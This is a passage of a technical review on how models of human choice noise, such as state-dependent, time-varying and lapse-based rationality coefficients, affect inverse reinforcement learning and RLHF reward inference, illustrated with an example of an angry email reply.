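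Some of the clearest evidence comes from mice. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports that mice were most likely to perform at their best when their pupils were medium-sized. In *Adrenergic Modulation of Cortical Gain and Sensory Processing* (2025), which tested mice on a visual task, a drug that suppresses noradrenaline release and one that raises noradrenaline levels both impaired performance. The evidence in people is less clear. *Behavioural and neural signatures of perceptual decision-making are modulated by pupil-linked arousal* found no significant U-shaped relationship with arousal, perhaps because the participants' arousal didn't vary enough.

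A simple model of an inverted U makes the logarithm of β a quadratic function of arousal A:

log β = b₀ + b₁A − b₂A², with b₂ above 0

β then peaks at A = b₁ / (2b₂). Below that level more arousal makes choices more consistent, and above it more arousal makes them noisier. A sleepy participant in an online gambling study and a furious person answering an insult could be on opposite sides of the peak. But the curve can accommodate almost any pair of conflicting results after the fact. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure the same people on the same task at low, medium and high arousal.

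We therefore can't assume in advance whether arousal raises or lowers β, and assuming that emotion always adds noise can exaggerate the inferred preferences. Suppose the person with the insulting message is as consistent when angry as when calm, with β = 3, and the log-odds of waiting are 3. The true reward difference between waiting and not waiting is then 1, but an observer who assumes that anger has lowered β to 0.5 divides 3 by 0.5 and infers a difference of 6. A more defensible model would start with a prior for the arousal coefficient centred on zero and let evidence from the same person and the same kind of task move it in either direction.

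## Noise that depends on the situation

In the email example, an observer who knew the person's β both on quiet mornings and after meetings recovered the true rewards exactly. A model can represent such differences by replacing the constant β with a function β(s), which gives each state its own level of consistency. Researchers have built such models mostly to account for skill, task difficulty or cognitive bias rather than emotion.

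### A separate β for every state

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, starts from a version of the Boltzmann model that gives a probability to a whole trajectory ξ (a sequence of states) instead of to one action at a time. Each state has a list of features φ(s), such as how much traffic a street has. Its cost, which is a negative reward, is θ_R · φ(s), where the weights θ_R measure how much the person minds each feature. With a constant β,

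P(ξ) = (1/Z) exp(−β Σ θ_R · φ(s))

The sum runs over the states in the trajectory, and Z makes the probabilities of all trajectories add up to 1. Lerner moves β inside the sum and makes it depend on the same features, with its own weights θ_β:

P(ξ) = (1/Z) exp(−Σ (θ_β · φ(s)) (θ_R · φ(s)))

Since the weights are the same in every state, they come out of the sum:

P(ξ) = (1/Z) exp(−θ_βᵀ Φ θ_R), where Φ = Σ φ(s) φ(s)ᵀ

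Φ is a square table. Its entry for each pair of features, such as traffic and crowds, is their product summed along the trajectory. The order of the two features doesn't affect the entry, so swapping θ_β and θ_R leaves the probability of every trajectory unchanged.

Suppose someone walking home minds crowds three times as much as traffic, so θ_R is 1 for traffic and 3 for crowds. Their θ_β is 2 for traffic and 1 for crowds. The table compares this with the swapped explanation on three streets.

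| Street | True cost | True β | Product | Swapped cost | Swapped β | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic 2, crowds 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Traffic 1, crowds 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Traffic 0, crowds 2 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The person's routes depend only on the products, so we can't tell the two explanations apart, however many walks we observe. But the crowded street is the worst of the three under the true costs and the best under the swapped costs.

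Lerner solves this by observing several people who share θ_R but have their own θ_β. Suppose a second walker has the same costs and a θ_β of 1 for both features, which gives products of 4, 8 and 12 on the three streets. For the swapped costs to give 4 and 12 on the outer two streets, the second walker's θ_β would have to be 0.5 for traffic and 3 for crowds, but the middle street's product would then be 10.5 instead of 8. Given enough varied routes, only the true costs fit both people, up to an overall scale.

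This works only if the two people lose consistency in different places. If the second walker's θ_β were also in the ratio 2 to 1, the swapped explanation would still fit both of them. Emotion could easily cause this problem, since most people are angrier just after an insult than just before it. The streets must also have features in common. If each street had its own cost and each person had a separate β for it, the observer could double the cost of one street, halve everyone's β there and predict exactly the same routes. (This trade-off between β and reward is not peculiar to Lerner's model.)

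Lerner considers it fair to assume a shared reward when experimenters give everyone the same clearly explained task. This assumption is much less plausible for people quarrelling with their colleagues. One could instead observe the same person in several moods, but this requires assuming that emotion changes the planner and leaves the reward unchanged (the exclusion assumption).

### Reweighting a state or adding randomness to it

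β(s) has a different meaning inside Lerner's sum from the one it would have in the standard Boltzmann formula for choosing an action (the action rule), where it would simply replace β. In the action rule, a low β(s) makes the person's choices in state s more random. Inside the sum, it shrinks the cost of being in s, which changes the choices that lead there.

Suppose the walker reaches a fork while calm and can take a quiet street with a cost of 2 or a crowded one with a cost of 4. With β = 1 everywhere, they take the quiet street 88% of the time. Now suppose crowds make them angry, so β falls to 0.25 on the crowded street only. Under the action rule, their choice at the fork doesn't change because they are still calm there, and they become erratic only once they are in the crowd. In Lerner's model, the cost of the crowded street becomes 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the model predicts that people will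 seek out places that make them angry, and this walker takes the quiet street only 27% of the time.

That prediction also depends on where the cost scale starts. Subtracting 4 from both costs gives −2 and 0, which does not change the prediction when β is constant. But with β at 0.25 on the crowded street, the weighted costs are −2 and 0, and the person again takes the quiet street 88% of the time. Anyone who uses the model therefore has to decide what counts as a cost of zero, which the standard model does not require when all routes have the same length.

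The action rule better describes an angry person who chooses badly in the moment. Lerner's version is closer to a change in the reward, and would suit someone who cares less about what happens to them in certain places.

Either way, a street has the same β every time the person walks down it, whatever their mood. Lerner acknowledges that some settings instead need a changing measure of attention, knowledge and mood. A modeller can add mood to the state description, if it can be measured, or let the noise depend on time.

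The evidence for the model is thin. In a small simulated grid world, Lerner generated trajectories from known weights and recovered those weights from a short list of candidates, but did not compile systematic results. If the trajectories came from one simulated person, the recovery could succeed only if the list or the prior excluded the swapped weights. Lerner also planned to fit the model to recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and to test whether the inferred reward led to better play and whether β(s) helped to guess a person's goal from the start of a route. Lerner did not run these experiments, so the paper does not show whether β(s) describes real people better than a constant does.

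### Estimating each person's skill

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, had more success with a related problem. Their method, ILEED, belongs to imitation learning, which copies behaviour without inferring a reward. It takes recordings of several people (demonstrators) doing the same task, along with a record of who did what, and estimates both the best policy and how skilled each person is in each state. The skill of person i in state s is

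ρ(s, i) = logistic(f(s) · ω_i)

The function logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The vector f(s) records how much each of several hidden skills matters in state s, and ω_i records how good the person is at each. The person follows the best policy π* with probability ρ and otherwise picks an action at random:

P(a | s, i) = ρ(s, i) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ(s, i)) / (number of actions)

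Unlike in the Boltzmann model, a person with low ρ makes bad mistakes as often as trivial ones.

Beliaev and colleagues give an example with three actions. In a state that needs only one skill, the best policy picks the actions 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. One person follows that policy, and another, who lacks the skill, picks them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. Ordinary imitation copies the average and picks the best action 60% of the time, while ILEED recovers the best policy's 80%.

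The same 80% could come from a best policy that always picks the first action and a person who follows it with ρ = 0.7. The example rules this out with another state, which needs the same skill plus one that the skilled person lacks. Neither person ever takes the first action there, so both must have full skill in that state. But if the skilled person's ρ were only 0.7 in the original state, their scores on the two skills would be 0.85 and −1.79. These add up to −0.94, which gives a ρ of 0.28 in the second state, so the person would take the first action there about 24% of the time.

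Beliaev and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. If the observer already knows f(s) and the states overlap enough in the skills they need, only the true best policy fits the data. If every state needed a different skill, the observer could again explain the same behaviour with a more decisive policy and less skilled people, much like doubling the cost of a street and halving everyone's β there. In practice the method also has to learn f(s) from the recordings, which the proof does not cover.

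Letting skill vary by state helped in only one of the four experiments, a simulation designed so that skill depended on the state. Three simulated people each mastered one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. ILEED's learned policy earned an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best of the three people and 0.19 for a version of ILEED with one skill level per person.

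Adding state-dependence did not improve performance in the two experiments with human data, one in which people steered a robot arm to put a nut on a rod and one in which they played chess endgames. This is weak evidence against state-dependent noise, since the robot data came from only six operators doing one short task, which left little room for anyone to be good at some parts and bad at others. Estimating one skill level per person did help. The robot's average success rate was 66.4%, compared with 61.6% for the best competing method, and the estimates ranked five groups of chess players in the right order.

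### Errors that go in one direction

ILEED treats every mistake as a random action, so it cannot represent a person who keeps making the same mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) addresses this with IRLEED, which, unlike ILEED, infers a reward. Each person i has their own β_i, which represents noise, and acts on a distorted reward with weights θ + ε_i, where θ is the true weights and ε_i is a systematic deviation. Both β_i and ε_i are fixed for each person across all states.

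The method fits θ, ε_i and β_i together, and people with a higher β_i have more influence on θ. Beliaev and Pedarsani tested it on a simulated grid world with five people at a time, across 121 combinations of noise and distortion. The resulting policies did 30.3% better on average than those from maximum-entropy IRL, which treats everyone as one person. The gain was largest when people consistently pursued a badly distorted reward, so modelling the distortion mattered more than modelling the noise.

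However, Beliaev and Pedarsani can't guarantee that the method finds the true reward. A person's behaviour depends only on the product β_i(θ + ε_i), so the method could set θ to zero and put everything a person seems to want into ε_i. They discourage this in larger problems by penalising large deviations ε_i, which favours a θ near the average of what people seem to want. This works well if people's deviations cancel out, as they tended to in the grid world, where each ε_i came from a distribution centred on zero.

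One could apply IRLEED to a single person by treating their calm and angry choices as coming from two demonstrators. But there would be no reason to expect the distortions to cancel out. Suppose the person seems to prefer waiting by 1 when calm and replying by 1 when angry. If β is the same in both moods, the squared penalty is smallest when the shared preference is zero, so the method would estimate that the person is indifferent. To get the calm preference, the modeller would have to fix ε at zero for the calm choices, which means assuming that the person's calm judgement is right.

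Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) also need outside judgement in *Imitating the Imperfect*. They assume that everyone mixes the same two ways of behaving, one optimal and one suboptimal, in different proportions. The suboptimal behaviour can have any pattern, as long as everyone shares it. Their method trains a classifier to guess who produced each action, then works out which actions are typical of the more skilled people. But the proportions are also unknown, so the recordings alone can't show which behaviour is optimal, and an expert has to judge at least one example. If the two ways of behaving were calm and angry, someone would similarly have to say which one reflects what the person wants.

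Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) avoid modelling the errors altogether in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They only put an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best achievable reward, and keep every reward function that respects all the limits. They prove that a maximum-entropy estimator with a fixed β for each person can stay wrong by a constant amount, even on data from which their own method gets arbitrarily close to the truth. The proof uses specially constructed datasets, so we can't infer from it how often this happens in practice.

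Their idea also applies to the insulting message, where the person sends the angry reply 5% of the time when calm and 38% when angry. Suppose the observer allows an average loss of 0.05 per message in the calm state and 0.4 in the angry one. The calm choices then limit the preference to between replying being better by 0.05 and waiting being better by 1.05. The angry choices are consistent with replying being better by as much as 0.64, so they neither narrow nor distort this range. However, the answer is vaguer, and somebody has to choose the limits on average loss. The range also always includes having no preference, since a person with no preference can't make a mistake.

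### Reliability that depends on the question

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two pieces of behaviour or two answers from a language model, and a reward model learns from their choices. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let β depend on the pair that a person compares:

P(x over y) = logistic(β(x, y) × (r(x) − r(y)))

They simulated four teachers, each with a β that is high in one region of the task and low elsewhere. A learner that sent each question to a randomly chosen teacher earned a reward of 396 at balancing a pole on a cart and 259 at making a simulated figure walk. When it always asked the teacher with the highest β for that question, it earned 756 and 890. The walking result is clear, but the pole results varied a lot between the five runs, with a standard deviation of over 300 in both conditions.

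The learner in these experiments used β only to decide whom to ask, and interpreted the answers in the usual way. For emotion, the equivalent would be to wait until a person has calmed down before asking. Daniels-Koch and Freedman set the β functions by hand and gave them to the learner, which they note would be impossible with real people. Some questions also fell outside every teacher's expertise, and choosing the best teacher helps little with those.

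With real annotators, researchers more often give each person one β. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes this as common and notes that it assumes a person is equally reliable in all contexts, though some newer models let β vary with the type of context. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a scale function of the person's context that can be zero or negative. A negative β reverses every preference in that context, so it would describe someone acting out of spite better than someone with a particular grudge.

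There is some evidence that noise depends more on the context than on the person. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences (2026)* examines how often annotators are inconsistent in two datasets of human judgements, PRISM and PluriHarms. Demographic, psychological and behavioural traits barely predicted inconsistency, and in PluriHarms it varied more between themes than between annotators. This supports making β depend on the situation, or on the person and situation together, though the analysis did not measure annotators' moods.

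### Setting β for each answer

Horter and colleagues, whose 2026 study is about cognitive bias, make β depend on the answer that the person chose. Horter and colleagues have a language model act as a judge, which reads the question, both answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a bias. The β for that comparison is then

β = logistic(k(τ − D))

The threshold τ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the larger of the two experiments, τ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β behaves almost like an on-off switch, falling from 0.998 at D = 0.2 to 0.002 at D = 0.6.

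They used two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring (relying too much on the first piece of information) and the gambler's fallacy. BRU has 205 questions, and CogBias has about 29,000 after the researchers removed those on stereotyping. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, then simulated biased annotators by marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and tested the language model on new questions.

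| Training | Correct on CogBias | Correct on BRU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Biased labels, fixed β | about 1.7% | 9–10% |
| Biased labels, β set for each answer | 67.6% | 49.2% |

A fixed β gave equally poor results at every value tried, from 0.1 to 1, as did a β chosen at random for each question. On BRU, the gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant because the test had only 21 questions. On CogBias, the gain was large, and the model's score on TruthfulQA, an unrelated test of truthfulness, did not noticeably fall.

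A short calculation shows why no fixed β could have worked. Let d be the reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one. For each question, training picks the d that minimises

−log logistic(β_c d) − 3 log logistic(−β_b d)

where β_c applies when the label favours the correct answer and β_b when it favours the biased one. At d = 0 this expression falls as d increases only if β_c is more than three times β_b. With a fixed β the two are equal, so the reward model always learns to prefer the biased answer. With D = 0.2 for correct choices and 0.6 for biased ones, β_c is about 400 times β_b, and the best d is about 5.6 in favour of the correct answer. The same arithmetic explains why the method still worked, though less well, with five biased labels for every correct one (53.5% correct).

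The method therefore depends heavily on the judge. The CogBias judge, a small model called Mistral-7B-Instruct, identified the more biased of two answers 82% of the time. For the 21 types of bias where it was above 85% accurate, training with a varying β beat training with a fixed β by more than 80 percentage points. For the four types where it was below 55%, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also checked the judge on 20 annotated examples of each type and reversed its scores for the types it tended to get backwards.

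Horter and colleagues also tested how much error the method could tolerate by adding noise to the judge's scores until the judge was right only 57% of the time. On average, the weights still helped slightly more than they hurt. But the researchers calculated this from the weights alone, without training new models, and a slight advantage would not outweigh three biased labels for every correct one.

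### A filter is not a model of noise

A model of noise gives the probability of each choice before the person makes it, and those probabilities must add up to 100%. A β that depends on the choice breaks this rule. Suppose the correct answer is better by 1, and β is 1 if the person picks it and 0 if they pick the biased answer. The formula then gives the correct answer a probability of 73% and the biased answer a probability of 50%, for a total of 123%. We can't use these numbers to predict choices, and putting them into Bayes' rule would not give a meaningful posterior. The method instead filters the data, keeping the choices the judge approves of and discarding most of the others.

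Only a filter could have succeeded here, because three out of four choices were biased, which is more than noise can explain. Horter and colleagues' results on BRU confirm this. With a β that depended only on how likely the question was to provoke bias, the result fell to 9.4% correct, about the same as with a fixed β. A β that depended only on the chosen answer gave 54.6%. They attribute the question-based β's failure to missing information about whether the person actually fell for the bias. But that β is the same for both answers, so it could not have reversed a three-to-one majority however well it identified the difficult questions.

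Filtering makes sense when there is a correct answer, as in a probability puzzle, but it is riskier for preferences. Suppose a judge gave every angry reply to the colleague a D of 0.6 and every decision to wait a D of 0.2. Waiting would then count about 400 times as much as replying. Someone who wanted the fight, and sent the reply 95 times out of 100, would still appear to prefer peace. This is a misattribution error, and more data would not correct it. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but argue that they override people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown them to be less rational. No comparable body of evidence shows which angry choices a person did not mean.

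We also learn little from their results about how emotion affects choices. A calm person can commit the gambler's fallacy, and the judge could recognise it from the text alone. Anger may not be detectable from a choice between two answers, so estimating a β that depends on emotion also requires some information about the person.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, come closer to emotion. They propose that stress or distress during annotation work changes which answers people prefer, and they put the person's state s into the reward itself:

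P(x over y | s) = logistic(r(x | s) − r(y | s))

If these shifts are independent and centred on a stable preference, they behave much like ordinary noise, and collecting more labels reduces their effect. If the same strain shifts many annotators' choices in the same direction, more labels won't help, and neither will checking whether the annotators agree. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no data. They note that RLHF datasets usually contain no direct measure of the annotator's state and no record of workload, breaks or what the annotator had to read beforehand.

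## Noise that changes over time

Moods can outlast the situations that cause them. Someone who reads an insult may still be angry five minutes later, while answering a harmless email from somebody else. A model can allow for this by letting β depend on time. In the simplest version, β follows a trend whose shape is fixed in advance. Other versions let β drift up or down, or let the person switch between consistent and erratic states that the observer can't see directly. Nearly all the evidence for these models concerns learning, inattention and fatigue, not emotion.

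### Trends

Jepma, Schaaf and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*, had 35 adults and 25 adolescents choose repeatedly between two boxes that paid varying numbers of points. One box was better by 10 or 20 points on average. After 20 choices, two new boxes replaced the old ones and the person had to start learning again. On the t-th choice in each block of 20, the model's rationality coefficient is

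β_t = θ(t/10)^c

The parameter θ is the value of β on the tenth choice, and c sets the direction and speed of the change. If c is 0, β stays constant. If c is 0.5, β starts at about 0.3θ and reaches 1.4θ by the end of the block.

The researchers tested each of four learning models with both a constant β and this trend. The trend improved all four models in both age groups. It lowered the deviance information criterion (a measure of fit that penalises flexibility, where lower is better) from 3,962 to 3,513 for the model that best described the adults, and from 3,996 to 3,866 for the adolescents' best model. The estimated c was positive in both groups, so choices became more consistent with practice.

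Jepma and colleagues warn that a rising β could also mean the model describes late choices better than early ones. But they also found a decline in exploration without using any of the learning models, by counting how often people picked the box that had paid less on average so far. Early exploration isn't necessarily a mistake, since people have to try both boxes to find out which is better.

The same formula could describe someone calming down, with t counting the minutes since an insult. The observer would need to know when the insult happened and to assume that anger always fades on the same schedule. A preset trend cannot represent a second insult that happens while the person is still calming down.

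### People who are still learning

Early choices can also look noisy because people don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries films from several genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. The person finds out how rewarding each choice was, but the observer sees only the choices.

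The paper considers two kinds of learner. A "no-regret" learner may follow any strategy, provided that the average reward they miss by not taking the best action shrinks towards zero. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the observer always guesses that the learner most wants whatever they chose last. Acting on these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than the limit on the learner's own losses. But the observer can't work out how much the learner values anything else. Someone who chooses the same film every night may dislike all the others or like them just as much, and both explanations fit the no-regret assumption.

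The other learner follows the Boltzmann model with a constant β that the observer knows, but acts on estimated rewards that approach the true ones over time. Here the observer can recover the whole reward function, up to an added constant. As in the email example, the method is to take logarithms of the choice frequencies and divide by β. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster than that, so the average error shrinks towards zero. (The guarantee weakens if the person hardly ever takes some of the actions.)

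Suppose waiting is better than replying by 1 and β = 3, but the person chooses at random for the first 20 messages because they don't yet know how the colleague will react. The method estimates a difference of 0.76 after 200 messages and 0.97 after 2,000, because the early mistakes become a smaller share of the data. This wouldn't happen with recurring anger, because the share of angry choices would stay the same however long the observer watched.

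Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a β that grows without limit could also represent exploration, but their guarantees are for a constant β. They also assume that only the person's knowledge changes, not the true rewards.

### Gradual drift

If nobody knows the shape of the change in advance, a model can let the logarithm of β take a random walk:

log β_t = log β_(t−1) + w_t

Each step w_t comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, and its variance sets how fast β can drift. The logarithm keeps β positive. *Perceptual sensitivity supports online control* uses a random walk of this kind for people on a treadmill with two belts, but there the threshold drifts (the difference in belt speed that feels like no difference) and the slope β stays fixed. A drifting threshold shifts decisions in one direction, while a drifting β only changes how consistent they are.

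Roboticists have tracked β from moment to moment for years, using simpler methods. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a small flying robot has to avoid a person walking through a room. The robot models the person as taking the shortest route to a known destination, with Boltzmann noise. It keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule each time the person moves. Between updates, it moves the probabilities slightly closer together so that older observations count for less.

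*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) writes a similar forgetting step as

new belief = (1 − ε) × updated belief + ε × starting belief

The insulting messages show why the forgetting step matters. Suppose the observer knows that waiting is better by 1, but not whether β is 3 or 0.5, and starts with even odds. After the person has waited 50 times in a row, an observer who never forgets would need to see eleven consecutive angry replies before considering the low β more likely. With ε = 0.1, the probability of the high β levels off at about 87%, and one angry reply cuts it to 46%. Reacting this quickly also causes false alarms in about one of every twenty messages from a calm person, because someone with β = 3 still sends an angry reply 5% of the time.

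Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated robot. When people walked straight to a destination in the robot's model, estimating β made little difference. When people had to step around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map, the robot that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance, and it reached its own goal sooner than robots with β fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked to a destination that wasn't in the robot's model, the robot that estimated β was several seconds faster than the other two and about equally safe.

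The people avoiding the spill were behaving sensibly, and they looked irrational only because the robot's reward function left out the spill. Fisac and colleagues therefore call β "model confidence" instead of rationality. A robot that only has to avoid a collision doesn't need to know whether the person is confused or has a good reason to swerve, because it should keep its distance either way, but an observer who wants to learn the person's preferences does need to know.

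The robot can partly deal with this by estimating the destination and β together. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) does so and allows both to change over time. The destination must still be on the robot's list.

### Switching between engaged and random choice

Attention can also fail abruptly. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic noise estimation*, model this with two hidden conditions. In the Engaged condition, the person follows an ordinary choice rule, such as the Boltzmann model. During a lapse, the person is in the Random condition and picks each option with equal probability.

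Two numbers govern the switching: the probability T_ER of going from Engaged to Random between one choice and the next, and the probability T_RE of going back. Let p be the probability that the person is engaged before a choice, π(a) the probability of the observed action a under the engaged rule, and n the number of options. The model gives the action a total probability of

P(a) = p π(a) + (1 − p)/n

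After seeing the action, the observer uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the person was engaged:

q = p π(a) / P(a)

The probability that they will be engaged for the next choice is then

p′ = q(1 − T_ER) + (1 − q)T_RE

Suppose waiting is better than sending an angry reply by 1.3, and β = 3. An engaged person then sends the angry reply 2% of the time, and a person in the Random condition sends it half the time. Before the message arrives, the observer thinks there is a 90% chance that the person is engaged. Then the person sends the angry reply.

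- The engaged explanation gets 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, and the random one gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.
- The probability that the person was engaged falls to 0.018 / 0.068, or about 0.26.
- If an engaged person stays engaged 95% of the time and a person in a lapse returns 20% of the time, the next choice starts at 0.26 × 0.95 + 0.74 × 0.2, or about 0.40.

If the person waits at the next message, the probability that they were engaged when making that choice recovers to 0.56. If they reply again, it falls to 0.03.

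The usual alternative is a constant lapse rate, which assumes that people choose at random on a fixed share of occasions. This is a special case of the switching model in which T_ER and T_RE add up to 1. The probability of a lapse is then the same whether or not the previous choice was a lapse.

### A missing preference can look like a lapse

Suppose that the insult was aimed at a friend, and that the person cares more about defending the friend than about keeping the peace. They read the message carefully and would send the same reply nine times out of ten. If the reward function has no term for the friend, the calculation doesn't change, and the observer still infers a 74% chance of a lapse, even though the person was acting on one of their strongest preferences.

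The model also makes this error hard to correct. In maximum-likelihood fitting, a choice influences the estimated rewards roughly in proportion to the probability that the person was engaged when they made it. The reply therefore counts about a quarter as much as a normal choice. If the person defends the friend three times in a row, the third reply counts about a hundredth as much. Li and colleagues regard this discounting as an advantage, and for real lapses it is, since it stops a few careless minutes from distorting all the estimates. But here it gives little weight to the choices that would have revealed the missing preference.

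If the supposed lapses nearly all go the same way, the modeller should look for a missing preference or a systematic deviation. Someone choosing at random between two options should pick each about half the time, so ten angry replies in a row would happen in about one in a thousand such runs. A one-sided pattern would be hard to see with only a handful of lapses.

Li and colleagues compared the lapses their model identified with response times in two datasets. The model was less likely to classify people as engaged when they responded unusually fast or slowly, which fits boredom and distraction. This suggests that many of the lapses were real. Response times wouldn't settle the case of the friend, because a person who feels strongly may also answer quickly.

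### Tests on simulated and real choices

In their main simulation, Li and colleagues had 3,000 simulated people each make 500 choices between two options. One option was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 choices. Each simulated person had one lapse, of any length up to the whole experiment. The switching model recovered people's learning rates and their tendency to repeat choices more accurately than a model with a constant lapse rate, though the advantage was small when the lapse took up less than a fifth of the experiment. With long lapses, the constant-rate model overestimated how randomly people chose while they were engaged and underestimated it during the lapse, because it applied the same lapse rate to every choice.

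The researchers then fitted both models to four existing datasets and compared the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC). Lower AIC scores are better. The score falls as the fit improves and rises by 2 for each extra parameter.

| Dataset | Average change in AIC from allowing switching | Clear improvement across the group? | Median gain in fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 mice choosing between two options with changing payoffs | −8.31 | Yes (p = 0.0002) | 0.29% |
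| 504 adults playing a card game with four decks | −2.79 | Yes (p < 0.0001) | 1.21% |
| 91 adults in a learning and memory task | −1.43 | No (p = 0.83) | 0.16% |
| 151 children, adolescents and adults in a two-stage choice task | −3.04 | No (p = 0.47) | 0.30% |

The gains were small for most individuals but very large for a few, so the method may be most useful for people whose data researchers would otherwise discard. Some behaviour was also less random than the model assumes. During supposed lapses in the memory task, people became much less likely to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded, but their tendency to switch after a failure changed less.

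The estimated β for engaged choices rose in both the card game and the two-stage task, although the overall gain in fit in the two-stage task wasn't statistically significant. This matters for IRL even where prediction barely improves, because an observer who averages lapses into β will infer too little from the choices people made while paying attention. The comparison is fairly strict, since the older model already allowed for a constant share of random choices and lacked only a way to identify when they occurred.

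### Annotators whose accuracy drifts

Much of the data for reward learning comes from people who label hundreds of items in one sitting. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, studied a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories. For 18 workers, accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower on the second 100 pictures than on the first 100. That is under 1% of the workers, but chance would produce only one or two such falls if everyone had a constant accuracy of 95%. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks, so these checks miss some of the people whose work deteriorates.

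No single trend would fit the accuracy of all three of the following workers. One was almost perfect for about 120 pictures and then got sharply worse. Another, who passed nine of ten attention checks, dropped to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch in the middle and then recovered completely, much like a lapse in the switching model. A third improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session and then declined. Other workers had no trouble with the same pictures, so the pictures didn't cause the drops.

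The effects may be larger in tiring professional work. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues used the three workers' records to test a system that decides, for each picture, whether to use its own classifier or ask the human. When they replayed the workers' real answers, a version that tracked changes in the worker's accuracy beat one that ignored them by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although 200 answers were too few to confirm the smallest gain. Most of the benefit came from learning each worker's typical accuracy curve in advance. In tests with simulated answers that followed the same curves, withholding all feedback about the worker's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped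 more when accuracy dropped unexpectedly, as it might after an insult.

Unlike these pictures, preferences have no correct labels. An annotator who starts choosing blunter answers late in a session may be tired, or may have worked out what they like.

Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, comes closer to modelling emotion with a system that chooses annotators by their current mood and fatigue as well as their past accuracy. Taking mood and fatigue into account reduced labelling errors, but the annotators were simulated, with mood varying over the day and fatigue lowering performance by a fixed 2% or 4%. The thesis shows that a system can use this information if mood and fatigue affect real annotators in this way, but does not test whether they do.

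### Replacing "random" with an emotional condition

An angry person rarely chooses at random, and even disengaged mice don't quite do so. *Temporal regularities shape perceptual decisions and striatal dopamine signals* fits a two-condition model in which a disengaged mouse gives little weight to what it sees but can still favour one side. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* describes a wider family of models in which each hidden condition has its own weights for sensory evidence, recent choices and recent rewards.

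Li and colleagues' method also allows this if the modeller replaces 1/n in the update with the probability of the action under an angry choice rule. Suppose an angry person would send the reply 80% of the time, and the observer again starts out 90% sure that the person is calm. Seeing one reply lowers the observer's confidence to 18%, compared with 26% when the alternative was random choice. Seeing the person wait instead raises it to 98%, compared with 95%. The angry rule favours one action, so each choice gives the observer more evidence about whether the person is calm or angry.

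The arithmetic is easy, but the modeller must estimate the angry rule, possibly from very little data. If someone is angry for one choice in twenty, 200 choices include only about ten made while angry. In Li and colleagues' real datasets, people were in the Random condition so rarely that the probability of leaving it was hard to estimate, even though the random rule has no parameters to estimate.

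The switching probabilities need to change too. With a constant 20% chance of calming down at each choice, a spell of anger lasts five choices on average, but the most common length is a single choice, and a person is no more likely to calm down after the tenth choice than after the first. A better model would raise the probability of calming down as time passes. Because anger tends to have a cause, it would also raise the probability of becoming angry just after an insult. The model might need several levels of anger as well, since the method assumes that a person is entirely in one condition for each choice.

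Another assumption is that people keep learning normally during a lapse but don't use what they learn. If anger also stops a person from noticing how the colleague reacts, what they know depends on exactly when they were angry. The observer would then have to consider every possible sequence of moods, so the simple update would no longer work. *Latent variable sequence identification for cognitive models with neural network estimators* offers a possible way around this by training a neural network to infer hidden conditions. It tests the network both on Li and colleagues' model and on models whose likelihood can't be calculated directly.

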